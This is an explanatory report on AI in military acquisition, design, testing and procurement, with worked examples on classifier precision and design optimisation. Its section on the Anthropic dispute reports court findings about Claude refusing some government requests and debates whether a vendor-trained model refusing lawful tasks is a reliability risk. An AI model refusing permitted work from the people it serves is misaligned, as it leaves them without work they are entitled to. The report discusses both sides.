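# Artificial intelligence in military technology: acquisition, design, manufacturing, operation and cyber operations

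## The stages of a military system's life and where AI enters

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that predicts, classifies, generates or plans. Most AI now uses machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of receiving them from a programmer, as older software did. Armed forces use AI in weapons, which are the subject of most public debate about military AI, and also to compare bids, design airframes, inspect circuit boards, schedule repairs and defend networks. A military system's lifecycle runs from the first requirement through purchase, design, production, testing, use and upkeep to retirement, and AI now informs decisions at every stage.

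This work is harder than most civilian uses of AI because wars are rare and differ from one another, which makes good data scarce, and because people in war often have to decide before they can check.

### Four kinds of AI

A classifier takes in an image, a sound or a radio signal and puts out a label, usually with a confidence score. For example, it might label part of a picture "truck" with a score of 0.87. An optimiser takes in a goal, a list of constraints and a range of options, such as supply routes, rotor shapes or repair schedules, and searches for the option that scores best. A language model, trained on very large amounts of text, takes in text and puts out text, including summaries, plans and computer code. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as databases or other programs. A controller takes in a stream of sensor readings and sends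 commands to motors or rudders many times a second.

These kinds of AI fail in different ways, which is the main reason to distinguish them. Evaluators can count a classifier's errors if they know the correct answers. An optimiser plans for the goal exactly as specified, so its plan doesn't account for anything left out of the specification. A language model can produce a fluent but false statement, and an agent can then act on it. A controller's error causes physical movement before anyone can intervene. Most real systems chain several of these kinds together.

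The gains that armed forces report from language models and agents are mostly time savings. Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, told a conference in November 2026 that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. Another cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. These figures come from the builders and measure speed, not how often the 90-second report is wrong compared with the 20-minute one.

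### One drone, from requirement to update

A small reconnaissance drone shows where each kind comes in. Its life begins with a requirement, which can be very short. In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced a home-grown replacement for the Mavic, a Chinese drone that both sides in the war fly for reconnaissance. He said it would have "the same camera, but with a longer flight range", according to Reuters' *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*. AI can inform such a choice by sorting thousands of flight logs and loss reports to find what units lack most. But if the logs come mainly from drones that returned, flat batteries will look like a bigger problem than enemy jamming, and the army will order thousands of drones with the wrong improvement.

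The next stage is the contract, where a language model can draft clauses and compare the bids with the requirement. If it overlooks a clause that leaves the supplier in sole control of the software, nobody notices for a year or two, until the army tries to install another firm's detection model and cannot.

In design, an optimiser trades battery weight against rotor size, camera and flight time. Fully simulating every candidate usually takes too long, so engineers give the optimiser a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of the simulation. Where the approximation is poor, the optimiser may pick a design because the model overestimates its performance. For example, a drone predicted to fly for 50 minutes may fly for only 30 in cold weather.

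On the production line, a classifier uses photographs of solder joints to pass or reject circuit boards. Rejecting a good board wastes it, but passing a bad one may cause a drone to crash in combat. Testers then decide whether the finished drone is ready, and AI can help them choose which situations to test. A poor choice of tests does more harm than a bad solder joint because it leads to approval of the whole fleet. If every test flight took place over green summer fields, for example, the detection model may fail over snow. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

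In use, a controller keeps the drone level in gusts, an optimiser may plan its route, and a classifier marks vehicles in the video. The marks go to an operator or into larger command software such as the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for targeting and command across the US military. If the classifier misses a tank, a patrol may encounter it without warning. The classifier may also mark a farmer's tractor as a launcher, and artillery may kill the farmer if people later in the process accept the mark.

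In maintenance, an AI model predicts which motors will fail and orders parts. If it is wrong, drones stand idle or crash. AI can also do less obvious harm by combining maintenance data with other records. In the same MeriTalk article, Garrett Lee, a sales executive in Broadcom's security division, described a hypothetical AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, readiness data and deployments. If someone asks it which units will struggle over the next 60 days, it produces an assessment of the force's weak points that no single document contained. That assessment may deserve a higher classification than any of the data behind it, a concern that holds even though Lee sells security products.

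When the enemy introduces a new kind of decoy, engineers retrain the detection model, and somebody decides whether to install the update on every drone that night. The new version may handle the decoy but do worse on ordinary trucks. Installing it across the fleet gives every drone the same faults at once, and the same is true if an attacker has altered the update. After a drone is retired, its footage may still be used to train its successors' models.

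Mistakes made at one stage also affect later ones. For example, if the requirement specifies a camera that captures too little detail, retraining the classifier years later cannot recover what is missing.

### Counting a classifier's errors

Suppose the drone's footage shows 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military vehicles and 9,900 are cars, tractors and sheds. A classifier that finds 95 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other objects will flag 95 military vehicles and 198 other objects, so about two-thirds of its flags will be wrong.

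It therefore flags 95 of the 100 military vehicles and misses 5. It also flags 2 percent of the 9,900 civilian objects, producing 198 false alarms. Of the 293 flags an analyst receives, only 95 are correct. The model's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is therefore 32 percent, although both of the original figures looked good.

The cause is the base rate, the share of military objects among all objects, here 1 percent. Civilian objects are so numerous that a small percentage of them outweighs a large percentage of the military ones. In general, with detection rate *d*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*,

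precision = *d·b* / (*d·b* + *f·*(1 − *b*)).

The same model's precision rises to 84 percent on a stretch of front where one object in ten is military, and falls below 5 percent over a quiet town where one in a thousand is. A precision figure without a base rate is therefore close to useless to anyone who plans to use the model somewhere else. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. The model judges 98 percent of the 10,000 objects correctly, but a program that never flags anything would get 99 percent right.

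To reach a precision of 90 percent in the original example, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent. They can lower it by raising the score at which the model flags an object, but then the model misses more tanks. A second, independent check helps more. If another sensor has the same two error rates and errs independently of the first, using it to check the 293 flags leaves about 90 true and 4 false ones, a precision of 96 percent. But an inflatable tank that triggers a false alarm with one camera will probably trigger one with another camera too, and a tired analyst who tends to agree with the machine adds little.

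Calibration is how closely a model's confidence scores match how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model assigns 0.9 to a group of flags, about nine in ten of them are correct. Calibration can fail for the same reason as precision. Developers often train a classifier on a set in which military objects are far more common than in the field, because it would otherwise have too few examples to learn from. On a set that is half military objects, the example model would have a precision of 98 percent. If the developers ship software that shows that figure next to each flag, an operator using it on the original 10,000 objects will read "98 percent" next to every flag, although only a third of the flags are correct.

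Systems trained on Ukraine's battlefield images analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70 percent of enemy targets in real time, according to the country's defence ministry, cited in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026). The scale is impressive. The 70 percent resembles a detection rate, but it counts targets that the systems *help* to identify, so it partly reflects human work. It also doesn't establish the systems' precision, which depends in part on the number of false alarms and on how much civilian traffic the feeds contained.

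### The lifecycle paradox

A classifier of this kind needs frequent retraining, as the enemy paints, covers and replaces its vehicles. The machine that carries it changes slowly. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, call this mismatch the lifecycle paradox. Governments buy defence hardware over decades, and European planners long accepted acquisition cycles of 10 to 20 years. Electronics, sensors and radios turn over every few years. Software and AI models have to change within days or hours. (The paper's own figures wander: in one place model updates take hours, in another days to weeks. The gap is enormous either way.)

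Getting permission to use new code is harder than writing it. Sofia and colleagues describe classical defence engineering as a fixed sequence in which engineers define requirements, then design, build, test, certify and field the system, and leave it unchanged afterwards. The certificate applies to the system as tested. They give the example of a system certified in 2025 that will have to carry models trained on data from 2040 without a full new certification. Repeating the whole process after each retraining would delay an update until the decoy it was meant to counter was no longer in use, while skipping re-examination altogether would leave the system with a certificate for an earlier version.

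Their remedy is incremental certification. Engineers divide the system into modules with documented interfaces and record which safety arguments depend on which module. When one module changes, they re-examine only the arguments that depend on it. This is plausible for a navigation program or a radio driver but harder for a learned component. Sofia and colleagues concede that existing safety standards were not designed for functions learned from data. Retraining can alter a neural network's behaviour on any input, including inputs that nobody meant to affect, so engineers who know which module changed still have to find out how its behaviour changed.

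The paradox also does not affect all systems equally. The white paper acknowledges that some have much shorter lives than others. Cheap drones are an obvious example, because an army that loses its drones within weeks can put new software on the next batch. Frigates and fighter aircraft stay in service too long for this. Even a new drone may depend on a radio standard, ground station and command network that are many years old.

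### The US strategy of January 2026

The US Defense Department, also called the Department of War, has responded to the mismatch by trying to speed up all its slow processes. In a memorandum issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Each project has a single accountable leader, must report progress monthly and is due to have a first demonstration by users within six months.

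Three of the projects concern fighting. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology firms to try out new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Ender's Foundry works on simulation. Two other projects concern intelligence. Open Arsenal is to turn technical intelligence about an adversary into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant is to replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure", which the memorandum does not define. The last two support the department's daily work. GenAI.mil gives the department's three million civilian and military personnel access to commercial AI models, and Enterprise Agents produces a playbook for building and deploying agents in office work.

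Hegseth writes that "Speed wins" and tells the department to regard slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The memorandum doesn't define "alignment", which researchers use for the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users intend. The newest commercial models should reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and buyers are to treat this as a primary criterion. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that is not in statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" to eliminate includes test and evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring.

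There is a serious case for this, since a two-year-old model may well be worse and less safe than its successor, and soldiers who wait for a perfect tool have none in the meantime. But the sentence on risk compares two quantities without estimating either. The memorandum requires metrics for deployment velocity, cycle time, usage and mission impact, and benchmarks for what it calls model objectivity, but it does not name an error rate. A project leader whose superiors rank them by speed has a clear reason to ship the classifier from the previous example and less reason to find out that two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

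The strategy also affects suppliers. It prescribes contract wording that permits "any lawful use" of a model, and in Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), lawyers who advise defence contractors expect this wording to conflict with the usage policies of commercial AI firms. Congress is moving somewhat in the opposite direction. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, both armed services committees' versions of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 include provisions that require AI governance frameworks and teams for model oversight. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive requirements that Congress enacts.

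Some projects moved quickly. The Department of War chose 25 companies from 133 submissions for a Swarm Forge trial in Florida in June 2026, according to Jamison (2026) in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*. Agent Network started the same month. Its agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders within seconds, according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department also promises rigorous testing and says the agents do not select or strike targets on their own. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a Google model and had gained more than 1.7 million users when ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. In September, Graham (2026) reported that the platform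 had had more than 2 million users in a single week (*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

### China, Ukraine and Europe

China's leaders have announced similar aims with less detail. At a Politburo session in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for an "intelligent military system", more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies", and rigorous, combat-oriented test and evaluation, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). Beijing's five-year plan, published in March, mentions unmanned and intelligent warfare and promises "green channels" to bring civilian technology into the armed forces faster. In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, Tang takes the plan's repetition of older goals as a sign that earlier reforms disappointed, and notes that civilian firms still struggle to enter the defence supply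 chain.

Ukraine has recent data from a large war, which the others lack, and has begun to share access to it. Its Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million frames from the battlefield. Britain became the first foreign partner in August 2026, and Denmark followed in November. Partners train and evaluate models inside the platform without direct access to the images, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026). Elsewhere in Europe, the announcements concern funding and software design. Sofia and colleagues list €150 billion in EU defence loans and a €115 million fund that aims to award grants within four months and get technology to soldiers within one to three years. Germany's D-LBO and France's SCORPION programmes are replacing closed command software with systems that can be updated separately from the hardware.

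## Buying AI, and using AI to buy

Commercial firms build most of the AI that armed forces now want, and they build it mainly for other customers. A navy specifies and owns the frigate it orders, whereas a defence ministry that buys a language model usually pays for access to a product that the vendor still owns and will replace within months. The ministry therefore has to use the contract to settle questions such as who may change the model and when, which a navy can settle with the shipyard's engineers.

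### Ways to buy

The most detailed evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO examined 13 purchases at four agencies and read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. Four of the purchases were military: the government's own Maven programme, whose image-recognition models propose targets for people to assess; Cyclops, targeting software for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle; Project Linchpin, the Army's infrastructure for building and testing AI; and NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot. GAO picked the 13 for variety, so they illustrate problems but don't show how common those problems are.

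US agencies normally buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook on competition, pricing and accounting. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that a contract under these rules can take two years to award, by which time the product is no longer new. An agency can save time by ordering through an existing contract, but it must accept that contract's terms. The disaster agency FEMA did this to meet a deadline and found that it could not require the vendor to test the product after the award.

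Congress also lets the Defense Department use "other transaction agreements", which are largely exempt from the usual procurement rules, for research, prototypes and follow-on production. In July 2025 the department signed such agreements, each worth up to $200 million, with four leading AI companies. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they liked the department as a customer despite its contract rules. They wanted agreements that they could negotiate, get quickly and adjust as a model developed. Bowne therefore recommends wider use of other transactions. However, GAO had earlier found that these agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency, and vendors' preference for lighter rules doesn't show that the department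 gets better models.

Most of the contracts in GAO's sample bought AI as a continuing service instead of a finished product. That suits software that needs regular checking and replacement, and officials on some of the most sophisticated programmes said that the vendor's service mattered more to results than the quality of the algorithm did. But the buyer has to keep paying. One proposal for the XM-30 set a licence fee of about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total, which implies a fleet of about 1,700 vehicles. The Army, which would still have had to buy the vehicles, turned the offer down. Linchpin's officials added that buyers tend to budget for training a model and forget the computing it needs for years afterwards.

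GAO also interviewed the Commerce Department for this part, and officials at all the agencies described the same six difficulties. They lacked data scientists and engineers who could judge a bid. They also struggled to secure rights to data and intellectual property, to match procurement timetables to the pace of AI development, to define requirements and contract terms, to test AI systems before and after purchase, and to understand prices.

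None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned from buying AI, because no policy required it. In January 2023, for example, Veterans Affairs retired a tool for spotting suicidal thoughts in survey answers because it decided the tool was not worth the extra cost. Its staff documented no lessons, even though the department was working on other AI for suicide prevention. GAO recommended that each agency require such records and share them through a common repository, and all four agreed.

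### What the contract has to settle

Data rights are hard to recover once a contract is signed. FEMA bought software that assessed disaster damage from aerial images, then could not share the results with other federal and state bodies because nobody had secured the right to share them. An army that made the same mistake could not pass its own detections to an ally. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, circulated a draft clause that strongly favours the buyer. Under GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, government data would include all user inputs and all system outputs, including logs and metadata, and would exclude only technical measurements, such as processing times, that contain no government data. Logs matter because an operations staff's recent queries would reveal a good deal about its plans to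 an enemy.

Being able to test a model is just as important. Maven's early contracts contained so few defined requirements that officials could not hold vendors to their weekly deliveries. The programme has since put performance measures into follow-on contracts, and it tries out models from several vendors under small contracts before committing to a large one. White House guidance from April 2025 recommends testing on data that the vendor cannot access and that resemble the data in actual use. For a drone's vehicle classifier, a usable requirement would name a detection rate, a false-alarm rate and the share of military objects in the test set, because a figure such as "98 percent accurate" would be worthless on its own.

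A model that nobody changes can still perform worse over time if the conditions it is used in come to differ from its training data. FEMA's damage model had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and staff expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images, which is another example of distribution shift. The staff did not document the problem, and FEMA kept the vendor for another 12 months before it retired the software. A contract therefore has to specify who keeps measuring performance, on whose data, and at what point the vendor must repair or replace the model. It should also cover what happens if the vendor releases a new version and the buyer wants to keep the old one until testers have finished.

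Buyers also risk becoming dependent on one vendor. Poland signed a five-year deal for Palantir's Maven Smart System on 27 November 2026, at an estimated cost of $300 million. According to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter about Palantir, defence minister Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz said that all servers and data would stay with the Polish forces and that no European supplier could offer the same capabilities. Even if both statements are true, Poland would still rely on Palantir to write and update the software, and having the servers would not help much if it wanted to leave in year three. The usual protections are a right to move data and models to another firm's system and clear prices for renewal. A buyer has to get these before signing, while vendors are still competing. A senior GSA official told GAO that agencies should avoid committing to one AI product when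 a better one may soon appear, and compared the risk to choosing AltaVista just before Google arrived.

### AI tools for procurement staff

Procurement offices have also begun to use language models for their own paperwork. Before the US Army asks for bids, its staff may have to write and reconcile hundreds of pages on what they need and which laws apply. The 418th Contracting Support Brigade has used three AI agents for such work since 8 April 2026, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. The agents draft market research reports, and they draft and check the work statements that tell bidders what they must deliver. They run on GenAI.mil, and other contracting offices can copy and adapt the agents' instructions.

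The reported time savings are large. The U.S. Army's *Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery* reports that a full package of requirements documents takes hours, or in some cases minutes, instead of weeks. According to MeriTalk, Kori McNabb, a senior procurement analyst at the Department of the Air Force, told a conference that AI had cut risk assessments from days to two or three hours. As with the 101st Airborne's agents, the figures come from the organisations involved and measure only time. If a quickly written work statement omits the terms on updates, the resulting cost may far exceed the value of the time saved.

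Comparing bids is more sensitive, because a losing bidder can challenge the decision. In one solicitation, US Special Operations Command told bidders that it might use AI to summarise proposals, check them against the requirements and point out strengths, weaknesses and risks. Government staff would still make every final judgement, according to Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*. The Army expected to fund two AI bid-selection tools in fiscal year 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Expands AI-Enabled Acquisition Effort With Source Selection Tools, ARP Prototypes*.

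Measured results are scarce. *Evaluating SBIR Proposals*, a 2024 study from the Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition repository, compared a language model's scores for small firms' research proposals with those of human evaluators. It tested how well the model identified the proposals that people had placed in the bottom quarter. With three different prompts, the area under the curve (AUC) was between 0.62 and 0.65. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random proposal from the bottom quarter below a random one from the rest. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, so the model got more than a third of such pairs wrong. Models have improved greatly since then, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones. Agreement with human evaluators is also an imperfect standard, because they may misjudge which projects will succeed.

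In a newer trial, three AI agents reviewed an $8.5 million bid to a fictitious agency. One covered procurement rules, one executive orders and one technical quality. They found gaps in the subcontracting documents, the security details and the cost justification. *Agentic AI just proved it can fix federal procurement* (Nextgov, 2026), written by the people who ran the trial, presents the result as proof, but a single invented bid cannot establish an error rate.

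Bidders use the same kind of software. Bid teams in *W-RAG* (2026), a paper on AI-drafted business documents, report saving 12 to 18 hours per team per week, and their users found the structure of the drafts highly compliant with the buyers' requirements. If one model writes bids to match the requirements and another checks the match, nearly every bid will pass. Compliance on paper will then do little to help buyers distinguish capable suppliers from those that only write good bids, so buyers will have to rely more on product trials.

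### The Anthropic dispute

A contract can also limit what the buyer does with a product. Holland & Knight's lawyers expected the department's "any lawful use" wording to conflict with AI firms' usage policies, and it led to a break with Anthropic, whose Claude models US defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. Most of the history below comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the two sides did not dispute most of it. Anthropic's policy for defence users was looser than its public one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but it had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

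In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft wording over the following months. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, the department would declare it a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. The court later observed that the department had threatened to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

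Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their latest draft contract.

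Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged his use of them in different courts. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In late March a San Francisco judge temporarily blocked the government's ban. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. The appeals judges were unwilling to manage the department's AI supply "during an active military conflict".

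On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what section 3252 allows. The department's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it, or see what military users ask. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model and cited a lack of trust instead. Lin added that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

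The appeals court ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, under the wording of the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that a company manipulates its product when it trains a model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. The majority cited government requests that Claude had refused and a disagreement over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. They thought it reasonable to fear that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

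Lin had given these incidents less weight. The refusals appear to be those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, where staff used the ordinary commercial Claude instead of the government version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. The technical findings are easier to reconcile. Anthropic cannot access or change a model after delivering it, but it decides how to train the next one, and that training could make the model refuse uses that written limits prohibit. The department evaluates each new version before approving it, which reduces this risk but cannot remove it, since no test covers every request.

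Since the appeal ruling, the department has told MeriTalk that it no longer uses Anthropic's products. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that reaches every contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The ban's reach is still unclear. In mid-October the department had not yet posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

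### Who should set the limits

Anthropic's best argument is that it knows its own product. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from an understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations. If a maker believes its model cannot reliably choose whom to attack, it has good reason not to sell the model for that purpose, because its errors will harm soldiers and bystanders. This argument applies better to autonomous weapons than to surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But it worried more that legislators had written existing law without AI in mind, and a software company has no special expertise on that question.

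A commander needs to know in advance what a tool will do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to the operational uncertainty created when the vendor of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception. Lin saw no evidence that the company had sought any operational role beyond its usage policy. Still, a phone call would take too long for an air-defence crew with seconds to act. A wrong refusal is also an error, and it can kill people. There is also a democratic argument for leaving these decisions to a president, whom voters can remove, rather than a chief executive, whom they can't.

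A buyer can respect both arguments by choosing another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department replace Claude. The courts have had to decide whether the government may go further and exclude Anthropic from other firms' defence work. The department does not seem to have insisted that every supplier give it complete freedom. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its contracts with the department do not allow mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those limits look close to the ones the department rejected from Anthropic, though they may differ in their wording or in who decides whether a use breaks them.

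GSA's draft clause would also let civilian agencies use AI for "any lawful government purpose" and would forbid refusals based on a vendor's discretionary policies, MeriTalk reported. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on Hegseth's January strategy, warns that such wording shifts responsibility for managing risk from the supplier to the government. A supplier that cannot forbid a use also has less reason to find out whether its model can do it safely.

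### The October 2026 guidance

The department's newest contract language concerns accuracy and political bias. On 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, who directs its contracting policy, issued templates to implement President Trump's 2025 order on "woke AI" (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026). The order sets two principles for language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty when information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means developers do not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

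It isn't obvious how to apply this to military work. Hegseth's January strategy had already called for "model objectivity". Mark Dalton, in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, asked what that would mean for an assessment of an adversary's intentions or a recommendation of targets. These involve forecasts and priorities, about which honest analysts may disagree.

The disclosure rules may prove more useful than the principles. The White House memorandum behind the templates, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), sets a minimum. Vendors must supply their acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model's training, known risks and test scores, guidance for users, and a channel for complaints. A buyer may ask for much more, including:

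- the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question
- the kinds of output that its filters block
- the methods and results of bias tests, such as paired questions on political topics
- any training abroad, and any changes to satisfy a foreign regulator
- controls that a reseller has added to the developer's model

Before signing a contract, a buyer could use the answer about filters to learn a lot about what the model is likely to refuse, which was the point of contention with Anthropic.

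Some information about AI models stays hidden from the agencies buying them. Vought tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The bias results come from the vendor's own tests, and a reseller may be unable to get any information from the developer. The memorandum exempts national security systems, including those for intelligence, command and weapons, but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too.

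If a user reports an answer that seems to break the rules, the vendor has 15 business days to reply to a written notice, according to MeriTalk. The department's offices may adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase. They must treat compliance as a material term, which gives them grounds to act against a vendor that fails to correct a violation. Three weeks is tolerable for correcting a slanted briefing paper, but a unit that gets a false answer during an operation cannot wait that long and has to rely on whatever testing was done before the model arrived.

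## Designing equipment and writing its software with AI

Once a buyer has decided what a machine must do, engineers generate candidate designs, predict how each will perform, and refine the best ones until one meets the requirements. Large teams of specialists now do most of this work by hand. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has a programme called *Symbiotic Design for Cyber Physical Systems* that aims to use AI to cut the time from a machine's first concept to its deployment from years to months.

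### The design loop

For the reconnaissance drone, engineers first turn the requirement into numbers. They might ask for at least 45 minutes in the air at minus 10 °C, with the specified camera and a total weight below 2 kilograms. They choose one goal, such as minimising drag, and treat the other requirements as constraints. Omissions can make a design worse. For example, if engineers optimise a ship's hull without modelling its propeller, the new hull can perform worse than the original because the propeller changes how water flows around the stern.

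Software then generates candidate designs, either by varying a few dozen dimensions or by using a generative model to propose whole shapes. Predicting their performance is the slow part. A detailed simulation of the air around one candidate can take hours on a large computer. At ten hours each, simulating 1,000 candidates would occupy one machine for more than a year.

Engineers therefore train a surrogate model, which predicts a design's drag from its dimensions in seconds. To train it, they run the slow simulation on a sample of designs and record each design's dimensions and simulated drag. The simulation company Luminary uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of simulations to train such a model, according to the US training and simulation association NTSA. Running that many simulations is worthwhile only if many projects share the model, for instance all projects that design swept wings.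 For a single project, engineers more often start with a few dozen simulations and add others one at a time.

The optimiser searches the surrogate's predictions for promising designs, and engineers run the slow simulation on the best few. A workshop builds one or two of those, and testers measure their performance in a wind tunnel, a towing tank or flight. Engineers use the measurements to correct the simulation and the surrogate before the next round. Naval architects use the same approach, and *AI in Ship Design* (2025) reviews their work on the flow around hulls and the strength of ship structures.

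Speed is most valuable early in the design process. In GovCIO Media's *AI Model Reimagines Spacecraft Procurement for the Pentagon*, Luminary's Alonso says engineers fix 90 percent of a system's performance and cost at the concept stage, often with only crude tools. The figure is suspiciously round, and Luminary has a commercial interest in it because it sells better tools. Still, changing a hull is much cheaper on a screen than after the shipyard has ordered the engines.

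### Choosing the next simulation

When each simulation takes a lot of computation, engineers need a rule for choosing which design to simulate next. Suppose they want low drag, and the best design they have simulated so far has a drag of 100 units. For each untested design, the surrogate predicts a drag μ and gives a standard deviation σ, which measures the prediction's uncertainty. Some surrogates, such as Gaussian processes, produce both numbers directly. With neural networks, engineers often train several and use the spread of their predictions as σ. The uncertainty is small near designs they have already simulated and grows with distance from them.

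They could always simulate the design with the lowest predicted drag, but then they would tend to test small variations on what they already have. A common alternative is to choose the design with the highest expected improvement. This is the average amount by which a design would beat the current best, counting a worse result as zero:

EI = (*D* − μ)·Φ(*z*) + σ·φ(*z*), where *z* = (*D* − μ)/σ.

Here *D* is the lowest drag so far, Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at *z*. The first term is large when the predicted drag is well below *D*, and the second is large when the prediction is uncertain.

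A design with a predicted drag of 98 ± 1 has a *z* of 2, so its expected improvement is 2 × 0.977 + 1 × 0.054, or about 2.0. A second design, at 100 ± 8, has a *z* of 0, so the first term is zero and its expected improvement is 8 × 0.399, or about 3.2. The engineers simulate the second design first, although it has only a 50 percent chance of beating the record of 100 and the first has a 98 percent chance. They do so because the second design might come in at 90, while the first is very unlikely to come in below 96.

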